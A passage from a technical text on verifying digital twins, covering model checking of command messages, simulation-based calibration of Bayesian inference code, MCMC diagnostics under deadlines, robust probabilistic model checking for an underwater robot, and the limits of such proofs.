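The missing rule could have more serious effects. Suppose the twin permits 3g turns, then detects wing damage and restricts the aircraft to 2g. If the 3g message is delayed and arrives last, an aircraft that follows whichever message arrived last will return to 3g turns with a damaged wing, even though the sensors, inference and planning all worked correctly.

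Writing the specification also exposed assumptions. To implement "use the most recent command", engineers have to decide what counts as recent, timestamp messages and say what happens to stale ones. The fairness assumptions require messages to get through eventually if the link keeps recovering, so the liveness guarantee does not cover a link that fails permanently. Huang and colleagues also assume that the sensors and receivers work and that the physics and predictive models are correct.

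The search took many hours even for a very small model:

| Change to the model | Distinct states | Time on a 64-core server |
|---|---|---|
| None (two sensors, three levels of health) | 12.6 million | 15 hours |
| One more level of health | 24.7 million | 45 hours |
| One more sensor | 13.5 million | 48 hours |
| Longer possible message delay | 15.3 million | 39 hours |
| Wider range of sensor noise | 15.8 million | 17 hours |
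| Carrying out a command and its physical effect as separate steps | 1.2 million | 2 hours |

The original twin of this aircraft used 24 strain gauges and 25 combinations of damage, far more than this search could handle. Huang and colleagues reply that small models expose many errors, and that adding another value is worthwhile only if it creates new behaviour. The stale-command fault supports this argument, since it needs only two commands. The last row of the table was a surprise, because more steps normally mean more states. Huang and colleagues suspect that the program was able to simplify the search more aggressively in that case, but the result shows how hard it is to predict how much computation a proof will need.

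Even if the specification is correct, showing that the twin's code follows it is a separate task. Adding a timestamp rule to the TLA specification, for example, does not add it to the code.

### Testing the inference code

Inference code is correct if it computes the posterior that the model and data imply. For the girder, an engineer can compare the code's output with the exact posterior. For harder problems, *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 120 models with reference samples from their posteriors. These are useful for testing a general algorithm but are unlikely to include a particular twin's model.

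Simulation-based calibration tests the code on the twin's own model, without needing the exact answer. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure. The tester draws a "true" value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, simulates readings from it and runs the code on those readings. The code returns *L* samples from its posterior, and the tester counts how many fall below the true value:

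$$r = \#\{\,l : \theta_l < \tilde\theta\,\}$$

If the code is correct, *r* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *L*, so a histogram of *r* over many repetitions should be flat. As with the probability integral transform, the shape of any departure from flatness shows whether the posteriors are too narrow, too wide or biased.

If a programmer enters the girder sensor's variance as 3 instead of 9, the code computes a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the error in its estimates, when the actual figure is 2.6. Its 90% intervals then contain the true value only about 68% of the time. This faulty code would pass a single test two times in three, and correct code would fail one time in ten. But over 1,000 tests, the true value would fall outside the faulty code's interval about 320 times, compared with about 100 for correct code.

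The original procedure cannot detect code that ignores the data and returns the prior, as Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. A girder twin that reported 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, whatever the sensor showed, would pass. They propose ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood of the simulated readings. Those readings are usually more likely under the true value than under random draws from the prior, so code that ignores them produces too many high ranks.

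Averaging over the whole prior can also hide errors that cancel out or affect only a few parameter values. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws the test values from the posterior given the observed data. In one of its examples, with 50 groups of five observations, the test around the observed data revealed a problem that the test over the prior missed even after many repetitions.

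The range of values over which the code needs testing shifts as a twin continuously updates. A test around a 10% loss when the girder twin enters service provides little evidence of how the code will behave at 25%. Repeating the test after every update may take too long. If each update takes two to seven minutes, as in the space habitat, 1,000 repetitions would take 33 to 117 hours on the same computer.

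### Inference with a deadline

Many twins have no formula for the posterior, so they sample from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm moves randomly through the possible parameter values and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Engineers usually run it several times from different starting points and compare the resulting chains using a statistic called $\hat R$, which is close to 1 when the spread of all the chains together matches the spread within each one.

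*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains, an $\hat R$ below 1.01 and the equivalent of more than 400 independent samples. The traditional $\hat R$, with a threshold of 1.1, did not detect a simulated chain that had only a third of the variance of the others. A chain like that has failed to explore the tails of the distribution, from which a twin calculates the probability of failure.

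Vehtari and colleagues recommend separate checks for the tails. These matter for the girder because its chance of exceeding the 20% limit is only 0.51%. On average, 400 independent samples contain about two beyond the limit, but there is a 13% chance that they contain none, in which case the twin would estimate the risk as zero. Estimating this probability to within about 10% takes some 20,000 samples, and estimating a risk of 1 in 100,000 with the same precision takes about 10 million.

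Good diagnostic results do not prove that the chains have converged, because every chain may have missed the same region. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". A deadline makes the problem worse, since the twin may have to act on whatever samples it has by then.

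Some twins can update both quickly and exactly. *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (Henneking, Camier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tsunami-warning twin for the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific coast of North America. The twin uses pressure sensors to infer the movement of the seafloor, which is described by a billion unknowns. Standard methods would take about 50 years on 512 graphics processors, but this twin computes the posterior in 0.2 seconds, exactly apart from rounding. This is possible because the wave equations are linear, the prior and noise are normally distributed, and the physics is the same whenever the earthquake starts, so nearly all the computation can be done beforehand. Many structural twins do not meet these conditions. For example, a beam's sag is inversely proportional to its stiffness, so the relationship between them is not linear.

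Another option is to train a neural network in advance to produce an approximate posterior almost immediately. These networks have no convergence diagnostics comparable to those for Monte Carlo, although Säilynoja and colleagues' test takes little compute to run on them. The approximation can be poor. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) compared several methods on wind tunnel data, and none produced properly flat rank histograms, even with 1,000 examples for correction.

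Engineers can guarantee how the twin responds to a failed check. If the diagnostics are not satisfactory by the deadline, the twin can discard the update and carry its last accepted posterior forward, so that it does not act on a calculation it could not complete. This makes the estimate less precise. For the girder, skipping one monthly reading raises the standard deviation from 1.6 points to 1.9.

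### Decisions based on learned rates

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, such as a crash. It normally needs exact rates for every event, but a system that learns in service has only estimates. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses ranges of rates instead, and recalculates them as the system operates.

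For events that happen regularly, a prior rate $\lambda_0$ counts as if it came from $t_0$ minutes of observation. After *n* events in *t* further minutes, the estimate is:

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

Suppose experts estimate that a fault occurs between 0.01 and 0.03 times a minute, and give this estimate the same weight as 50 to 200 minutes of data. After three faults in an hour, the lowest updated estimate is 5/260, or 0.019, and the highest is 4.5/110, or 0.041. The observed rate of 0.05 lies outside this range because the prior still has a lot of weight. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a confident but wrong prior likewise needed many more observations to correct, so the true rate may lie outside the interval.

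Catastrophic damage needs a different method because the robot should never observe it. The experts state only how confident they are that the rate of such damage lies in each of a few ranges. The calculation then finds the lowest and highest estimates consistent with those statements and with the time passed without such damage. This extends the conservative Bayesian inference that assessors use for failure rates.

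The model checker then turns ranges of rates into a range for the safety property. Take a robot that keeps trying to clean an underwater chain, succeeding at rate *c* and causing catastrophic damage at rate *d*. The chance that it causes damage before it succeeds is:

$$P(\text{damage}) = \frac{d}{c + d}$$

If *d* is at most 0.001 a minute and *c* is between 0.05 and 0.2, the probability is at most 2%, which satisfies a 5% limit. If a run of failures reduces the lower bound on *c* to 0.01, the upper bound on the probability rises to 9% and the robot should move on.

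Zhao and colleagues' case study simulates an underwater robot that inspects six chains holding floating wind turbines in place and cleans them where necessary. The robot must clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of mission failure at or below 5% and having enough energy to finish. At the third chain, all eight candidate plans were acceptable before the first attempt, seven after one failure and five after two. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three others and skipped one.

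The robot has to consider up to 64 plans at the first chain and 32 at the second, and the model checker accounts for almost all of the computing time. The number of plans doubles with each chain added to the mission, so a mission with 20 chains would have more than a million. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that more unknown rates require more computation.

The adaptive twin of the Hörnefors bridge could use a similar calculation to check its maintenance plan each time it revises its deterioration rates. But the twin has to infer the bridge's damage, whereas the robot can observe whether it has cleaned a chain. Zhao and colleagues designed their method for systems whose true state is observable. They suggest combining it with models of hidden states, but know of no suitable verification tools for hidden-state models that run in continuous time. An ageing asset's rates also change, so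 someone has to detect the change and restart the estimate.

### Twins with learned components

Neural networks are even harder to verify. *The Composition of Digital Twins for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that formal methods often scale poorly to complex twins and that developers mostly rely on semi-formal methods such as testing in simulation.

One response is to check a network's outputs without analysing the network. In *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, Naeem and Seceleanu (2025) ran a neural-network twin of an industrial boiler on chosen inputs. They then used a model checker to compare the inputs and predictions with a formal statement of the system's requirements. The method exposed prediction errors, but it covers only the inputs tested.

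*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends concentrating proofs on the interfaces around a learned component. A contract states what the component may assume and what its output must satisfy. For the networks on the Hörnefors bridge, the contract might assume that all ten sensors work and that the trains resemble those in the training data. The networks must then not confuse damage levels more often than the twin's error table allows, and must report "unknown" when an assumption fails. Engineers could then try to prove that the maintenance rule is safe if the networks satisfy the contract. Whether they satisfy it remains a statistical question, and so far the only evidence comes from simulated recordings.

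### What stays outside the proofs

The twin of the girder with seized bearings could pass every check in this section. Its messages arrive in order, its code computes the posterior exactly, and its decision rule correctly allows heavy trains while the estimated loss is below 20%. But the estimated loss is 17% and the true loss is 22%, so heavy trains cross when they should be stopped. Simulation-based calibration cannot reveal the error because it generates its test readings from the twin's own model, which assumes the bearings move freely. Talts and colleagues state that the method tests only the computation.

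Readings from a faulty sensor can pass the same checks, since a timestamp doesn't show whether a reading is correct. Detecting either error still requires independent measurements.

No proof can establish that engineers listed the right hazards. The aircraft's specification allows for late and reordered messages but doesn't model an attacker, so a forged command with a recent timestamp would pass the freshness check. The specification also requires structural health never to increase. That is reasonable during one flight but false when a mechanic replaces the wing, so an engineer who extends the specification to the aircraft's whole life has to notice that the requirement no longer holds.
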